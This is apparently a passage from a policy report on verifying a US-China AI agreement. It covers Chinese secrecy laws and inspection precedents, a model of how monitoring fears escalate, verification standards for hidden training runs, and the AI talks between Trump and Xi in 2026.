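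### Who decides in Beijing

The standing committee of China's legislature ratifies treaties, but the Communist Party's leadership decides what it approves. China signed the test ban treaty in 1996 but has never ratified it, and officially the legislature is still considering it. Most outside observers think Beijing is waiting for Washington to ratify first.

Responsibility for AI in Washington is spread across several agencies, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. An AI agreement would also involve several parts of the Chinese government. The Foreign Ministry's arms control department already handles AI. The same article quotes the state security minister, Chen Yixin, who wrote in September that AI "fundamentally transforms the form of military struggle". His ministry hunts foreign spies and would surely have a say in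 whether to admit an AI inspector that the Americans trust.

Chinese law would give that ministry strong arguments. The State Secrets Law covers science, technology and the economy as well as defence, and a 2024 revision extended protection to sensitive "work secrets" that don't qualify as state secrets. A 2023 revision of the counter-espionage law covers documents and data that bear on national security, even if they aren't marked secret. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, nobody in China may give data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official permission.

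Under these laws, the leadership can permit inspection, but cooperating without explicit instructions is risky for anyone below it. In 2010 a Chinese court sentenced Xue Feng, an American geologist, to eight years in prison over the purchase of an oil industry database. His defense said that nobody had classified the database when he bought it. An engineer at a Chinese data center who had to explain an odd record to foreign inspectors would have reason to say as little as possible.

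The best evidence that Beijing can relax its secrecy rules is its August 2022 agreement with Washington to let American regulators inspect the audits of Chinese companies listed in New York. Chinese officials had cited secrecy to block these inspections for more than a decade. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that would remove the companies from American stock exchanges if the refusals continued. After the agreement, more than 30 American inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining audit files and interviewing staff. The American regulator declared that it had complete access for the first time.

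Two features of the deal would probably recur in an AI agreement. The inspectors worked in Hong Kong, away from the companies' own offices, and the most sensitive companies were already leaving the New York exchange when the inspectors arrived. Five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, had announced their departure two weeks before the agreement. The threat of losing access to American investors was also strong, but Washington has nothing equivalent to offer Chinese AI developers unless it is willing to bargain over chips.

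China also has a long record with arms inspectors. It joined the IAEA in 1984 and agreed four years later to let the agency inspect civilian nuclear plants from a list that China draws up. Its Additional Protocol with the agency took effect in 2002, almost seven years before the American one, but deals mainly with China's nuclear trade with countries without nuclear weapons. Chemical weapons inspectors have visited Chinese plants hundreds of times. In 1997 China, Russia and three Central Asian states agreed to limit their forces within 100 kilometres of their shared borders and to inspect one another.

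Beijing does not reject foreign inspection on principle, but it has been wary of inspections that rely on American intelligence. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China agreed to an inspection in a Saudi port with American advisers present. The inspectors found none of the chemicals, and Washington refused to apologise. During the test ban talks three years later, China wanted each inspection to require approval by a two-thirds majority of the executive council, while the United States wanted a simple majority. They compromised on 30 votes out of 51.

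That compromise shows that Washington and Beijing can bargain over the terms of inspection. A bilateral AI agreement would have no 51-member council to vote, so it would need another way to decide when a suspicion justifies a closer look.

### Daley's loop

The objections in the two capitals can strengthen each other. Daley describes the process as a loop with four steps:

1. A government fears that monitoring will reveal its secrets, so it limits what inspectors can see.
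2. The limits leave the other side less certain that the government is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement on the other side point to the uncertainty and demand a higher standard of proof.
4. The higher standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the fear of spying.

Advances in AI let a rival infer more secrets from the same data, and more efficient training methods make cheating easier to hide. Daley concludes that a better monitor can make agreement less likely.

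Whether the loop gets out of control depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a host withholds 10 of 100 possible points of access, and the resulting demands frighten it into withholding more. If each round of withholding is 60% as large as the last (6 points, then 3.6, and so on), the total never exceeds 25 points and an agreement may survive. If each round is 20% larger than the last, the host has withheld about 99 points after six rounds, counting the first.

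The third step depends on an argument that Daley takes from the political scientist Nancy Gallagher, who wrote a history of the politics of nuclear verification. Instruments have measurable limits, such as the smallest test they can detect, and evasion has costs, but no measurement can determine how much remaining risk is acceptable. Political actors decide that, and whether they call verification "adequate" depends partly on whether they want the treaty.

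The history of the word supports her. As monitoring improved greatly, the standard it had to meet also rose. The Nixon administration promised "adequate" verification of its agreements with the Soviet Union. The Reagan administration called this too weak and demanded "effective" verification, meaning the United States would detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added that verification should also detect patterns of marginal violations. Five years later, the one-tonne condition on the chemical treaty combined both tests with a numerical threshold.

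For AI, negotiators would have to settle how large a hidden training run inspectors must be able to detect, how reliably and how soon. Baker's standard would be very hard to meet, since a marginal violation might be a run slightly over the limit. Detecting a violation "in time to respond" would also be difficult. Daley warns that detecting a run after the developer has finished and copied the model gives no warning.

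The precedents only partly fit the loop. In the test-ban talks, Soviet limits on inspection left doubt, and American opponents of a ban exploited it. But Washington reduced its demand from 20 inspections to seven as seismology improved, whereas under the loop the demand should have risen.

In the chemical weapons debate, the treaty's opponents wanted less access to American plants and more certainty about everyone else's. The loop understates this problem, because the doubts in one capital can come from limits that its own legislature demanded. If the Senate insisted that no records leave an American data center, China could insist on the same, and senators could then complain that nobody could check what China was doing.

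The test ban treaty doesn't fit the loop well, because more access could not have satisfied senators who worried about the reliability of American warheads. Some of the Joint Chiefs' opposition in 1963 also had nothing to do with inspection. Senators who believe the United States should win an AI race would vote against a slowdown even if China allowed resident American inspectors in its data centers.

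To slow the loop, Daley proposes a requirement he calls filterability, under which host governments could check for themselves what a monitoring system collected, kept and disclosed. Cankaya's design, in which the host recomputes the hashes that leave the building, is an attempt to meet this requirement. Daley also wants a jointly trusted panel, with disclosed funding and independent replication, to test claims about evasion before political positions harden. He models the panel on an international group of scientists that spent two decades testing methods later used for the test ban treaty.

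That group helped governments reach an agreement, but the Senate rejected it. Shared tests can probably narrow an honest disagreement about what instruments can detect, but they would do less to persuade senators with other reasons to vote no.

### What was on the agenda at the end of 2026

Trump and President Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. No official account of the talks lists data center inspections.

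| Subject | Status by the end of November | Would anyone inspect anything? |
|---|---|---|
| Warning each other about serious AI incidents | The leaders agreed on a channel in September | No, each government would report its own incidents |
| Testing advanced models before release | The US expects the two sides to exchange methods | No, they would share methods and not access |
| Keeping humans in charge of military AI | A spoken understanding, according to the US | No |
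| "Joint guardrails" on AI | Trump announced them without details | Unknown |
| Visits to each other's nuclear laboratories | Informal talks | Possibly, but not of AI |

At their May summit in Beijing, the leaders agreed to start government talks on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. In June, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) predicted that the way the two governments were organised would hold the talks back as much as mistrust. An inspection agreement would need both the skill to test models and authority over national security, and neither government had an institution that combined them.

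On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed in New York that the US and China alert each other to serious AI incidents. He presented the proposal as a way to communicate, not a treaty, according to Stanciuc (2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). American officials kept chip export controls, which Beijing has consistently wanted to reopen, out of the talks. Excluding the controls removed what may be Washington's best means of persuading China to accept inspection.

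Four days later, Xi visited the White House and urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). Roytburg (2026) noted in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the first round of talks had taken place while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. The summit produced the incident channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Trump's preferred name for talks on AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue would meet by November.

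An incident channel could work without inspectors, but only if one government chooses to call and the other chooses to answer. In February 2023 Chinese officials didn't take American calls about a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. According to The Straits Times, Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, says Chinese officials won't speak until the top leadership has agreed on a response, which can take days. An inspecting party that asked a Chinese site to explain a failed check might wait just as long.

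Bessent described the dialogue's aims again in November. He expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. That would bring American and Chinese evaluators into contact, and they might eventually agree on what a test should measure, but it would not let either country test the other's models.

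Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent then told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese state news agency's version was more general, quoting Xi as saying that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found that no written statement included the understanding, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how it would work.

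This promise would be much harder to verify than a limit on training. An inspector would have to examine military command systems, which each army would be least willing to show a rival.

The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ reported that he gave no details. The announcement was a change, since he had long argued that regulation would help China win. But he also opposes "globalist regulation" and anything that would "stifle" the technology, according to VOA. Even the White House accord with American developers is voluntary. An international agency with a right to enter American data centers would be hard to reconcile with those statements. A deal between two leaders might be easier for him to accept.

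Some Democrats want much more. VOA quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari, who wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. If Trump reached an agreement with China, some of its strongest supporters might be Democrats who oppose him on most other issues, but he would also need the votes of many Republican senators.

Specialists disagree about how much to ask of the dialogue. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would put some constraints on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects that this treats the talks as an arms control negotiation. It also says that a more limited proposal by the analyst Paul Triolo, for a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines, is too ambitious for the next phase.

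Unofficial talks have gone further than official ones. In September 2026, participants in a long-running dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University published recommendations that news reports compared to nuclear safeguards. Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposed that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wanted a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control". As in the official talks, the proposals that The Straits Times describes do not include inspectors, and neither government has publicly endorsed them.

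The closest thing to inspection under discussion concerns nuclear weapons. Mint's *US, China discuss visits to nuclear sites* reports that American and Chinese officials have talked informally about visiting each other's nuclear laboratories, and that the Chinese side raised the idea first. The United States has also been open to discussing test sites. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) describes the Trump administration as pushing for the visits. The two countries had not reached an agreement by early October.

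The two countries have tried something similar before. In the 1990s, American and Chinese weapons scientists visited each other's laboratories and worked together on ways to guard and track nuclear material. The exchanges ended after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead designs. Since 2025, American law has barred Chinese citizens from the non-public areas of the US nuclear weapons laboratories unless the energy secretary grants a waiver.
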